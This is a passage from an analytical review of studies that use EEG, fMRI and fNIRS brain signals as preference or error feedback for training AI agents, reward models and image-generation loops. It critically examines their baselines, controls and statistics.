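As the agent improves, errors become rarer and the brain's response to each one may grow stronger, but false alarms make up a larger share of the penalties. When only 1 per cent of actions are wrong, the decoder in the example above produces 198 false alarms for every eight errors it detects. Xu and colleagues reduced the weight of the EEG signal over time, which limits the effect of these false alarms. Wang and colleagues, whose work Poole and Lee review, had the agent request feedback only when it was uncertain about an action. Errors should then make up a larger share of the actions people judge, which raises the decoder's precision. People also don't have to watch the agent do things it already does well.

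### Knowing that something was wrong

An error response gives an agent less guidance when the agent has more possible actions. In a game where it can only go left or right, learning that left was wrong means right was correct. In a maze with four directions, three options remain. A robot arm with seven joints can move in countless other ways, most of them also wrong. The person may have objected to the arm's speed, its grip or its distance from the bottle, but the error response is much the same in each case, so the agent has to vary its behaviour and wait for further responses to find out which it was.

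The absence of a response is even less informative. The person may have looked away, or the decoder may have missed the response, yet many systems treat the absence as approval. Some errors are also easier to miss than others. In the maze, Xu and colleagues' decoder detected 77 per cent of moves in a wrong direction and 72 per cent of the times the agent wrongly stayed still. A larger difference could teach an agent to do nothing when in doubt.

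Poole and Lee suggest recording gaze alongside EEG, which could show whether the person was looking at the gripper or the bottle when the error response occurred. They also describe work by Batzianoulis and colleagues that infers a reward from whole robot movements, using the probability of an error response to decide how much each movement counts. The agent can then learn from movements that people accepted as well as those they objected to.

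## EEG judgements of text, images and products

An error response shows that a person noticed something wrong. But people may like one answer much more than another without finding an error in either, so a preference decoder needs a signal that grows with liking. Marketing researchers have looked for such a signal by recording EEG while people view products they might buy.

### Products, commercials and faces

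In *Cerebro*, Agarwal and Sivakumar (2019) tried to rank products from brain signals alone. They used recordings from a marketing study by Telpaz, Webb and Levy (2015), in which 14 people looked at each of ten consumer products 50 times. The same people then chose between the products in pairs, seeing each of the 45 possible pairs six times. A product's preference score was the number of times it was chosen, up to a maximum of 54.

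The ranking relies on the N200, a dip in the EEG voltage between 200 and 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and on the strength of the beta rhythm, here 13 to 26 cycles a second. Products that people liked less produced a deeper dip and a stronger rhythm. Agarwal and Sivakumar measured the dip in two ways and the rhythm in one. A vote among the three measures picked the preferred product in 66.7 per cent of all pairs, and in 82 per cent of pairs with very different scores. Telpaz's team had reported about 60 per cent. Agarwal and Sivakumar found their features by trial and error on the same recordings, so accuracy may be lower on new ones.

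For each person, the Cerebro program then fits a linear model to the differences in these features between seven of the products, and ranks the other three. Agarwal and Sivakumar scored the rankings with a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It starts from the sum

Σ_i s_i / log₂(i + 1),

where s_i is the preference score of the product in place i, and divides it by the same sum for the correct order. Cerebro averaged 0.92 out of 1, which sounds better than it is. If three products have scores of 30, 20 and 10, even the exact reverse of the correct order gets 0.79. Random rankings of these products averaged 0.87, so Cerebro covered a little over a third of the distance between chance and a perfect ranking. It did about 20 per cent worse if it had trained only on a person's seven favourites, which suggests that calibration should include things people dislike.

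These results also depended on repetition. The program used one set of features per person and product, drawn from 50 viewings, whereas people usually read a chatbot's answer once. Agarwal and Sivakumar designed Cerebro for a consumer headset, but the recordings came from electrodes along the top of the head, where most headbands have none.

The N200 may not be a general sign of liking either. *The Study of Human Preference Based on Integrated Analysis* (2025) reports earlier findings that it reflects preference only when people compare similar products, not when they judge a product by itself. Cerebro's participants saw the products one at a time, but the same ten appeared repeatedly, which may have encouraged comparison.

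None of this shows that EEG works better than asking people what they prefer. Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Machines learn neuromarketing*, point out that very few earlier studies had checked whether EEG improved on people's own reports, and that one of those few had found no improvement. They recorded EEG from 33 people watching commercials for six food products, but two of the recordings were lost. The participants filled in a standard advertising questionnaire and then chose between the products. Using the questionnaire and EEG together, a model could tell a person's most preferred product from their least preferred one 68.5 per cent of the time, 4.07 percentage points more than with the questionnaire alone. If each of the remaining 31 people contributed one such comparison, that gain is little more than one additional correct prediction.

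Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021), in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, recruited 31 people at the University of Helsinki and showed them 240 computer-generated faces at a rate of two per second. Each face appeared about six times in total. After each of three blocks, the participants clicked on the faces they had found attractive, which gave every face a rating from 0 to 3.

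The average EEG response increased with these ratings. Near the front of the head, the voltage 250 to 350 milliseconds after a face appeared rose from 0.23 µV for a rating of 0 to 1.22 µV for a rating of 3. Further back, a later positive wave also grew with the rating. But this wave is larger for anything people are looking for, and participants had been told to make a mental note of every attractive face. Part of the response may therefore come from finding a target, so it might be weaker in someone just browsing.

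Davis and colleagues then trained a decoder for each person and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was 0.35 for a simple linear decoder and 0.41 for a neural network, compared with 0.53 for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because always answering 0.5 would have an error of only 0.37 when the four ratings are equally common, as they were after Davis and colleagues balanced each person's data. The linear decoder did slightly better than that, and the neural network did worse.

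The decoded ratings then went into a collaborative filter, the kind of program that recommends films by finding people with similar taste. In its simplest form it predicts person u's rating of face i as

r(u, i) = Σ_k p_uk q_ik,

where the numbers p describe the person, the numbers q describe the face, and training finds the values that best fit the known ratings. Other people's responses can thereby correct a noisy reading from one person without forcing everybody to have the same taste. With a tenth of the ratings missing, the error of the neural version fell to 0.29, close to what the filter achieved with the ratings that people had given by clicking. Some of this improvement could come from general agreement about which faces are attractive. Comparing the filter with each face's average rating from the other participants would have shown how much it learned about individual taste.

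### Film reviews as preference data

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) applied EEG decoding to the training of language models. No EEG dataset existed for that purpose, so they used one from reading research, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus (ZuCo), which contains simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking recordings. In the part they used, 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and judged whether each was positive, neutral or negative. The eye tracker recorded when the reader's gaze reached each word, so the researchers could extract the EEG for that word, which they represented as 840 numbers.

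The labels came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, from which ZuCo took the sentences. Of these, 140 were labelled positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative. Harada and Oseki turned the labels into pairs by treating every positive sentence as preferred to every neutral or negative one. Nobody asked the 12 readers which sentences they preferred, so a reader who liked a negative sentence more than a positive one would still count as preferring the positive one.

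Their decoder was Llama-3-8B, modified to output a single score. It received the EEG features alongside the text, much as GazeConcat adds gaze, and was trained on pairs with the usual loss. The researchers divided the sentences into ten groups and tested the decoder on each group after training it on the other nine, which gave 3,640 test pairs. They also tried the instruction-tuned version.

| Input to the decoder | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
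|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3 ± 0.6% | 79.1 ± 0.9% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9 ± 1.1% | 81.6 ± 0.5% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4 ± 2.8% | 77.4 ± 2.3% |

Adding EEG to Llama-3-8B therefore corrected a net 130 or so of the 3,640 pairs. The text-only result looks low, since ordinary sentiment classifiers get well over 90 per cent of clearly positive and negative sentences right. Distinguishing positive from neutral sentences is harder, and about 360 training sentences is not many, but a better text model would have left less room for EEG to help.

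Harada and Oseki also don't explain how they combined the 12 readers' recordings. If they averaged them, the noise would fall by a factor of about three and a half, and a developer wanting the same accuracy would need 12 people to read every text.

They then used the decoder's labels and DPO to train GPT-2-large, an older language model with 774 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. For comparison, they trained one copy on labels from human sentiment ratings and another on the text-only decoder's labels. Only 47 of the sentences had human ratings, so all three copies learned from the same 506 pairs. GPT-4o judged which model's reviews were more positive. The copy trained with EEG beat the original GPT-2 and did about as well as the other two, or slightly better.

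This shows that labels from a decoder with access to text and EEG can steer a language model. It is weak evidence that the EEG helped, because the text-only labels worked about as well. Labels from the decoder given random numbers, which were still right three times in four, might have worked too, but Harada and Oseki did not train a model on them. Sentiment is also a poor stand-in for preference. Given the start of a review that asks whether anyone needs a 77-minute film to explain why a relationship fails, the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. Readers deciding whether to see it would probably prefer the honest review.

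### What random numbers can show

With random numbers in place of EEG, the decoder was less accurate than with text alone. Suppose that the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected sentence varies from pair to pair according to a normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s. The decoder is right whenever the gap is positive, so its accuracy is

Φ(m/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. An accuracy of 79.3 per cent means that m/s is 0.82. If the random numbers add their own scatter to the gap, with a standard deviation of n, the accuracy falls to

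Φ(m/√(s² + n²)).

It reaches 75.4 per cent when n is about 0.64 times s.

With only about 360 training sentences, the model has few examples from which to learn to ignore meaningless numbers. Each word comes with hundreds of random numbers, and some combinations will match the training labels by chance. The numbers also uniquely identify each sentence, so the model can memorise which sentences won their comparisons without learning from the words. New sentences come with new random numbers, so whatever the model learned from the old ones adds scatter to its scores.

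The 7.5-point difference between EEG and random numbers therefore overstates what EEG contributed. Compared with text alone, adding EEG raised the decoder's accuracy by 3.6 points, and adding random numbers lowered it by 3.9. Beating random numbers also doesn't show that a signal is useful. If a sensor's data lowered the decoder's accuracy slightly, to 78 per cent, it would still beat the random numbers by more than two points, although the developer would do better without it.

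EEG features may well interfere with a decoder less than random numbers do, even if they contain nothing useful. Hakim and colleagues cite correlations of 0.8 to 0.98 between neighbouring electrodes, so 840 EEG features contain far fewer independent quantities than 840 independent random numbers and give the model fewer ways to memorise its examples. Harada and Oseki specify that their random vectors had the same dimension as the EEG vectors, but matching the dimension does not reproduce these correlations.

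A fairer control would swap the EEG recordings between sentences, so that the decoder received real EEG with realistic correlations, but from someone reading a different text. Even this control would not prove that the useful signal came from the brain, because the EEG features depend on when and for how long the reader looked at each word, and eye movements also add voltages to the recording. ZuCo includes eye-tracking data, so comparison with a decoder trained on text and gaze could show whether the EEG adds anything beyond gaze.

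The same model of accuracy suggests another check. If text and EEG make unrelated errors, and the decoder combines them in the best possible way, then

d² = d_text² + d_EEG²,

where d is m/s for the combined decoder and the other two terms are the corresponding values for each source alone. To get from 79.3 to 82.9 per cent, EEG alone would have to rank about 69 per cent of the pairs correctly. Harada and Oseki report no decoder that uses only EEG. A result well below 69 per cent would suggest that some of the gain had another cause, such as the additional input making the model harder to overfit.

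*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, presented at ICML in 2026, recorded EEG from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from models that can process both images and text. This task is much closer to the work of the annotators who train chatbots. The recordings contained information about preferences, and related more closely to human labels than to AI-generated ones. Real EEG consistently did better than noise, but adding it to existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone.

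These findings are compatible. If a reward model is right 75 per cent of the time and an EEG decoder 55 per cent, the formula limits their combined accuracy to 75.4 per cent. If the decoder is right 60 per cent of the time, the limit is 76.4 per cent. Learning to combine them from a small number of examples can easily reduce accuracy by more than these gains, and the possible gain is smaller still if the EEG partly duplicates information the reward model already gets from the text.

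### Using EEG to decide when to revise

In Zhang and colleagues' image system, the EEG works as a switch while the system is running and does not train the generator. A mistaken reading therefore affects only that image, whereas a mistaken training label can influence everything a model later produces. The researchers intend the system for people who cannot speak or type, for example because of ALS, but tested it on healthy volunteers.

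Ten people, aged 21.5 on average, completed 130 trials each. In each trial, the participant read a prompt for five seconds, saw an image beside it for three, and then rated the image as satisfying or not. The prompts covered 14 kinds of difficulty, including counting objects and matching a certain style. After removing inconsistent ratings and balancing the classes, the researchers had up to 50 satisfying and 50 unsatisfying trials per person. Their best decoder, built on a model pretrained on a large collection of EEG, was 80.68 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, reached 77.85 per cent.

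Accuracy would probably be lower in use. People who gave an image two different ratings were presumably unsure about it, and a working system can't leave such images out. If 15 per cent of images were like this and the decoder performed at chance on them, its overall accuracy would fall to 76 per cent. The decoder also relied on a button press to time the EEG, and some of the intended users could not press a button.

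Zhang and colleagues argue that the decoder detects an evaluation rather than preparation to move a finger. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the button press, and the electrodes over the brain's movement areas contributed least. This is reasonable evidence against finger movement, but not against eye movement. The frontal electrodes, which are closest to the eyes, contributed most, and removing them lowered accuracy to 75.88 per cent. The paper describes filtering the signal but no step for removing eye movements. Someone checking whether a picture shows seven ice cubes may move their eyes differently from someone who saw at once that it was right. A system could use that difference, but an eye tracker might detect it without an EEG cap.

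In the full loop, the generator makes an image, the decoder checks the person's reaction, and a second model rewrites the prompt if the person seems dissatisfied. The second model is instructed to fix whatever does not match the request and to reinforce the important constraints. The system allows up to five revisions. Five people judged the results with explicit ratings rather than through the decoder.

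| Image generator | Satisfactory, first image | Satisfactory, after the loop | Mean rating out of 5, first image | Mean rating out of 5, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.33% | 27.62% | 2.56 | 3.08 |
| Wanx-v1 | 6.67% | 17.62% | 2.62 | 2.91 |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33.33% | 65.24% | 3.34 | 3.81 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.05% | 80.48% | 3.31 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.76% | 92.38% | 3.67 | 4.16 |
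| Doubao-seedream-3-0 | 55.24% | 92.38% | 3.64 | 4.06 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.10% | 95.24% | 4.13 | 4.23 |

All seven generators improved, but the table compares a first attempt with the result of up to five further attempts. Neither the table nor the appendices include results for a system that made the same number of revisions without EEG.

Two very different explanations would fit the result for GPT-4o Image. Suppose that rewriting the prompt has no effect, so every new image has the same 64.76 per cent chance of being satisfactory, and that the decoder correctly recognises 80 per cent of satisfactory images and 80 per cent of unsatisfactory ones. The loop would still end with a satisfactory image 88 per cent of the time, because the decoder would reject most unsatisfactory images. All of the improvement would then come from the EEG, and replacing the decoder with a coin toss would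 leave the success rate at 64.76 per cent. Alternatively, if rewriting the prompt made 92 per cent of revised images satisfactory, revising every image once without EEG would match the reported result.

By the same calculation, selection alone would raise the figure for Stable Diffusion XL from 3.33 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the reported figure after the loop is 27.62 per cent. Unless the decoder was far better than 80 per cent, rewriting must have caused much of the increase.

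Zhang and colleagues report that ratings for GPT-4o's images rose steadily over five rounds, and take this as evidence that EEG guides the improvement rather than merely triggering random restarts. But the EEG does not influence what the second model writes. That model receives the image and the prompts, and would produce the same criticism if a timer had started the revision. Repeated criticism and rewriting should produce a steady rise whether or not a person is watching.

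Several comparisons could separate the two explanations. One system could revise every image five times, and another could revise at random, as often as the EEG system does. A third could use an automatic score to determine when to revise. Zhang and colleagues already calculate such a score for each image, the probability that a separate model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture matches the description. If this score worked as well as the EEG decoder, EEG would be unnecessary for catching wrong counts or missing objects, though it might still help with taste.

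EEG could also be useful without improving the final images, by reducing the number of images the system generates. In the example with an 80 per cent decoder and no benefit from rewriting, the system makes an average of 1.7 images per prompt, whereas one that always revises five times makes six. To show such a reduction, the researchers would have to report how many revisions each system needed to reach the same success rate.

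The reported success rates also differ between the appendix and the main results. The appendix gives around 70 to 75 per cent for the strongest commercial generators on the difficult prompts, while the main results give those generators between 55 and 65 per cent on first images and above 92 per cent after the loop.

### Labels and baselines compared

The three recent studies differ in what their decoders learned to predict and in what they compared the EEG with.

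| Study | Label | Result without EEG | Noise control | Result with EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Oseki | Sentiment class of the sentence | 79.3% from text | Yes, 75.4% with text and random numbers | 82.9% with text |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | Preference between two answers | Existing reward models | Yes, real EEG did better | No better than the reward models |
| Zhang and colleagues, decoder | Participant's own satisfaction, rated twice | 50% by guessing | None | 80.68% |
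| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o loop | Rating of the final image | 64.76% for first images | None | 92.38% after up to five revisions |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable. Harada and Oseki's decoder used both the text and the EEG, and its labels follow from the text, so a model that read the text perfectly could predict them without EEG. Zhang and colleagues' decoder used only the EEG, and its labels came from the person whose EEG was recorded, which makes 80.68 per cent the more striking figure. But they don't report how well a model could predict the same ratings from the image and prompt. Many of their prompts have requirements that anyone can check, such as seven ice cubes and three coins, so most people would reject the same failures.

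*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* gave EEG the hardest test because it combined EEG with a reward model, which had already learned a good deal about which answers people prefer. But the reward model gives every user the same score for the same answer, so it can't predict everyone's preference correctly when people disagree. Researchers could therefore test the combination separately on pairs of answers that participants disagreed about, where an individual's EEG could add the most.

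## Blood-flow signals: fMRI and fNIRS

Blood-flow recordings are much slower than EEG, but they can show where in the brain a reaction took place. Decision researchers have used them to look for brain areas where activity rises with how much a person wants something. Activity in such an area would be the closest thing in a recording to r, the score in the pairwise loss.

### Finding a value signal

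Researchers first measure how much the person wants each item, often with an auction that rewards honest bidding. The person bids for a snack, a computer draws a random price, and the person buys the snack at that price if the bid was at least as high. Because the bid doesn't set the price, bidding less than the snack is worth to them only risks missing a good deal, and bidding more risks overpaying.

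The person sees the items one at a time in the scanner. For each location v in the brain, the analyst then fits

y_v(t) = a_v Σ_k h(t − t_k) + b_v Σ_k w_k h(t − t_k) + n_v(t),

where h is the haemodynamic response, t_k is the time at which item k appears, and w_k is the person's value for it minus their average value. The first term captures the response to seeing any item at all, and b_v measures how much the response at that location grows with value. If b_v is 0.1 per cent per dollar, a chocolate bar with a bid of $3 produces a response 0.2 percentage points larger than a bag of crisps with a bid of $1. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* uses this kind of regression on bids for food. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* applied it to four kinds of goods at once. Activity followed people's preferences in much the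 same regions whichever kind of goods the researchers left out.

The analyst repeats the regression for every box in the brain. If the boxes are 3 mm on each side, there are about 50,000 of them, and a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would pick out about 500 by chance. Researchers therefore set stricter thresholds, require neighbouring boxes to show the same effect, or test only regions chosen in advance.

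Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 such studies with 3,857 participants in total and a median of only 17 per study. For every point in the brain, they compared the share of studies that reported an effect within 10 mm with the share expected if the locations were random. They excluded results from tests of preselected regions because including them would have exaggerated how often effects occur in the regions researchers most often choose to test.

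Two hundred of the studies reported brain areas where activity rose with value. Of these, 72.5 per cent found such activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and 56 per cent found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the midline behind the forehead. Among the 77 studies that reported activity falling with value, 28.6 per cent found it in the striatum and 15.6 per cent in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The front lower part of the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded both when people faced a choice and when they received the outcome, for money as well as for rewards such as food. Bartra and colleagues call these regions a "valuation system".

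Some studies found that activity in the anterior insula (a fold of cortex at the side of the brain), the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the thalamus rose with value, while others found that it fell. A response to arousal would produce this pattern. Suppose a region responds strongly to both winning and losing $5 but weakly to nothing happening. Its activity will seem to rise with value if a study compares winning with nothing, and to fall with value if it compares losing with nothing. Researchers who only offer rewards can't distinguish such a region from one that follows value.

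Even activity in the striatum is an ambiguous sign of value. In an experiment with 18 people, *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value but not salience, which is how much an outcome stands out, whether good or bad. Activity in the ventral striatum followed both. The word "bleach" in the carpet answer could therefore raise activity there because it is startling, even though it lowers the answer's value. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) later pooled only experiments that used the auction. Its conference version covers 24 experiments with 731 participants and again finds that activity in the ventral striatum rises with the price people will pay.

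All of these regressions predict brain activity from a known value. Producing a training label requires the reverse, inferring the value from a single response. A single response can carry little information about value even when a region's activity tracks value reliably on average.

### One person's choice and everyone else's

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, tested the reverse direction. Thirty people in a scanner decided whether to fund 36 documentary films then raising money on Kickstarter. They saw a picture from each appeal for two seconds and its description for six, and then had four seconds to press "yes" or "no". They had $5 to spend, and one randomly chosen decision counted for real. After the scan they rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it had made them feel. Weeks later, when the appeals had closed, 18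 of the 36 had reached their funding targets.

The researchers then tried to predict two things, each person's own decisions and which projects succeeded on the internet.

| Information used | Own decision | Internet funding |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (plus decisions, for internet funding) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in preselected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both of the above | 85.7% | 56.5% |
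| Activity in the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in each column. Brain activity predicted a person's own decisions far less accurately than their ratings did, and adding it to the ratings did not improve the predictions. The ratings had an advantage, since people gave them after deciding and may have adjusted them to match their decisions. Even so, a decoder that is right 57.8 per cent of the time would be a poor replacement for recording people's clicks.

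The second column is more surprising because brain activity forecast other people's behaviour better than the participants' own decisions did. The useful activity was in the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the ventral striatum. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict a person's own decisions but did not forecast internet funding. Genevsky and colleagues propose that an early emotional reaction, which they associate with the nucleus accumbens, may be similar in most people, while the later weighing of considerations differs from person to person.

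The forecasts are less impressive than the comparison with behaviour suggests. Ten of the 12 projects with a picture of a face succeeded, compared with two of the 12 with a picture of a place and six of the 12 with mostly text. The rule "faces succeed, everything else fails" would have been right for 26 of the 36 projects, or 72 per cent, without a scanner. The rule would probably do worse on new projects, because it was derived from these 36. Still, it's easy to tell from a brain scan whether someone is looking at a face or a place, so the whole-brain forecast could have relied partly on the type of picture. The association with the nucleus accumbens is a stronger result, because it remained after the researchers controlled for picture type.

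A second study, with 32 people and 36 other projects, gave similar accuracies of 55.8 per cent for behaviour and 61.1 per cent for the preselected brain regions. But 22 of the projects failed, so predicting failure every time would also have been 61.1 per cent accurate. The researchers compared their result with 50 per cent, and report balancing the two outcomes only for the individual decisions.

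Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, wrote the explanation as a model. The utility of option o for person i is

U_io = V_ao + V_io,

where V_ao is a part that people share and V_io is particular to the person. Averaging over N people leaves V_ao unchanged, and if the individual parts are unrelated they shrink by a factor of √N. But if the sample consists of people with similar tastes, such as students at one university, their individual parts point in the same direction and no amount of averaging removes them. A signal that mostly reflects V_ao would avoid this problem.

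To test it, they used scans of 37 people looking at crowdfunding appeals and 40 people choosing videos, and collected new choices from 2,956 and 992 internet users. Activity in the nucleus accumbens was associated with the internet users' choices in both experiments. Together with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, it explained 25 and 22 per cent of the differences in popularity between items, whereas the scanned people's own choices explained 10 and 0.5 per cent. The researchers then divided the internet users by how closely they resembled the scanned people in age and other characteristics. In the crowdfunding experiment, the scanned people's choices forecast those of the most similar quarter but not the least similar, while the brain signal forecast both quarters' choices about equally well. Responses in the nucleus accumbens were also more alike from person to person than those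 in the medial prefrontal cortex. Scanning 20 to 25 people seemed to be enough for a forecast.

According to *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, similar forecasts exist for songs, small loans, advertisements and online videos, and most of those made with fMRI rely on the ventral striatum. A developer who wants one reward model for everybody could in principle use such a signal to score answers. But the signal's advantage is over the choices of a few dozen people in a laboratory, and chatbot developers already collect choices from thousands of people and can recruit annotators who resemble their users. A system that has to learn one user's taste needs V_io, which this signal seems to leave out.

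### Whether the response repeats

A decoder fitted to a person on Monday is useful only if the same reaction looks similar on Friday. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between people's typical responses and σ²_within is the variance between one person's responses on different occasions. At 1, each person gives the same response every time. At 0.4, 60 per cent of the variance in a set of single measurements comes from the occasion and only 40 per cent from lasting differences between people.

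Most reliability studies of the reward response use the monetary incentive delay task, in which people see a signal that they can win money and then have to press a button quickly. In *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024) analysed this task in samples of 60, 81 and 119 people, each scanned on two occasions. Every fMRI analysis involves choices about smoothing, head movement and the comparison condition, so they tested 240 combinations. Even the best combination gave a median ICC of only 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the sample. Much of the improvement in reliability came from comparing the reward signal with the task's unmodelled rest periods instead of a signal for no money. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a difference from rest includes seeing a signal and preparing to press a button,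 as well as anticipating a reward.

Low reliability may come from noise in the scanner or from real change in the person. Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, scanned four people about twice a week and obtained 44 usable sessions. Reliability between sessions was very low, and measurement error did not explain it. Mood and alertness accounted for up to 31 per cent of the variation in one participant. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* similarly reports that the two halves of the data within a session agreed reasonably well, with ICCs of at least 0.47, but that agreement between sessions stayed below 0.4.

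However, *Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia* found moderate reliability in the ventral striatum over about 90 days in healthy people, but poor reliability in patients.

These results are a serious problem for research that compares people. Mattoni and colleagues calculate how many people a study needs to detect a true correlation of 0.3 between a brain response and a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80. It needs 361 people if the brain response has a reliability of 0.30, and 1,087 if it has a reliability of 0.10.

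The damage to preference labels depends on how reactions change between sessions. Suppose answer A produces a response of 0.2 per cent and answer B one of 0.5 per cent, but the reader is tired on Friday, which lowers every response by 0.4 percentage points. If the reader sees both answers on the same day, the difference is 0.3 in favour of B on either day, and the pairwise loss depends only on that difference. But if the reader sees A on Monday and B on Friday, the responses are 0.2 and 0.1, and the decoder picks the wrong answer. If tiredness instead halved every response, two answers seen on Friday would keep their order, but the gap would shrink to 0.15 and noise would make more labels wrong. A study that wants preference labels from a scanner should therefore show both answers in one session and recalibrate often.

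### Training models on brain scans

Scans can also shape a model without anyone decoding a preference from them. An early example is *Using Human Brain Activity to Guide Machine Learning* (2018) by Fong, Scheirer and Cox. They trained programs to recognise what a picture showed, such as an animal or a building, using pictures that someone had viewed in a scanner. A separate classifier tried to recognise the same category from the brain activity, and its confidence c, between 0 and 1, became a weight for the picture. The loss for a picture was

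(1 + c) · max(0, 1 − z),

where z is positive if the program classifies the picture correctly and grows with its certainty. If z is 0.5 for two pictures, the one with c = 0.9 has a loss of 0.95 and the one with c = 0.2 has a loss of 0.6. Training therefore concentrates on pictures that produced a clear response in the brain. The finished program needed no scans. The method improved recognition, more so for older, hand-designed image features than for features from neural networks.

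Brain-tuning gives the recording a larger role. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), Moussa, Klakow and Toneva took speech models that had learned from audio alone and trained them further to predict the fMRI responses of people listening to stories. The loss is the average squared error over V locations in the brain,

(1/V) Σ_v (y_v − f_v(x))²,

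where x is the audio, y_v is the recorded response and f_v is the model's prediction. After brain-tuning, the models relied less on simple properties of the sound and did better on tasks that depend on meaning. In 2025, Moussa and Toneva trained models on several listeners together and reported that predicting a new listener's responses then took about a fifth as much data.

These models acquired better representations, the internal descriptions of pictures or sounds that a program can use for many tasks, but they did not learn preferences. If two people hear the same story and only one enjoys it, they still process mostly the same words, and responses to the words make up much of what the model has to predict. The loss does not reward identifying which listener enjoyed the story. Enjoyment may leave traces in the recording, but someone would have to ask the listeners about it before a decoder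 could identify those traces. Fong and colleagues' weights have the same limit, because a high c means only that the category was easy to recognise from the brain activity. A person's brain activity can clearly indicate a spider whether or not the person likes spiders.

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on fMRI recordings. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes reinforcement learning from the human brain but presents no experiment. The paper describes training on brain data as "largely unexplored" for high-level cognitive functions.

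Judging by the crowdfunding results, such a reward model might gain about one percentage point in accuracy. Suppose an existing reward model ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly, and an fMRI decoder is right 57.8 per cent of the time, as it was for funding decisions. If their errors are unrelated and they are combined optimally, the formula used for EEG gives a joint accuracy of 75.9 per cent. Scanner time costs hundreds of dollars an hour, so collecting more clicks would be a much cheaper way to try for the same gain. A scanner study could still be worthwhile on pairs where people disagree, if it found activity that reflects individual taste more strongly than activity in the nucleus accumbens does.

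### Decoding a robot's performance with fNIRS

fNIRS can't reach the striatum, but it is cheap and comfortable enough to use while someone watches a machine at work. Santaniello and colleagues, at Tufts University, tested whether a headband over the forehead could show how well an agent was doing. They recruited 25 people and used three tasks from standard reinforcement-learning software: a robot arm that moves a cube to a goal, a spacecraft that lands between two flags, and Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes.

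In the passive version, people watched an agent that began each attempt acting well and might later begin to fail. In the robot's milder type of failure, it moved smoothly to the wrong place. In the worse type, its joints jerked at random and it sometimes threw the cube. In the active version, people steered the agent with a keyboard or game controller. Each person completed three or four of the six combinations, each lasting two to five minutes.

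The researchers labeled the agent's actions by comparing them with those of ten programs that were already good at the task. At each moment, they measured how far the agent's action was from the action each program would have chosen, and averaged the ten distances. They also classified every action after the start of a failure as "optimal" or "suboptimal", and a three-class version added "worst-case".

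They report results as F1 scores, which combine precision with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

A decoder with a precision of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.64, below their average of 0.7, because the formula penalises a gap between the two. The table shows scores for a single person and, in the other rows, averages over the six combinations.

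| Training and test data | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, tested on the same person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group, tested on the same group | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| A group, tested on a new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on the new person | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The researchers fine-tuned the group's decoder by training it further on a fifth of the new person's data. They report that this raised F1 by 17 per cent for two classes and 41 per cent for three, but these are relative gains from a starting point at or below chance. The scores they list for the six combinations imply a smaller gain for two classes, of about 13 per cent. Calibration used only one minute of data, a fifth of a five-minute task, so longer recordings might help more.

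Performance on new people dropped even more sharply for the decoders that predicted the exact distance from good play. They explained about 80 per cent of the variation in that distance for people they had trained on, but were mostly useless for new people. In the best combination, fine-tuning on 30 per cent of the new person's data raised the variation explained from 1 per cent to 23 per cent.

Differences between people's brains can explain some of this gap, but how the researchers divided the recordings may also explain some of it. They started a new window of five to seven seconds every one or two seconds. A six-second window shares three quarters of its data with the next one if they start 1.5 seconds apart. If the program assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, most test windows had a near-copy in the training set, usually with the same label, because an agent that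 had started to fail kept failing. A decoder could then score well by recognising which moment of the recording a window came from. The filter also kept drifts as slow as one cycle in 1,000 seconds, longer than any of the tasks, and these would help to identify the moment. The paper gives the sizes of the sets but doesn't describe a step that keeps overlapping windows in the same set.

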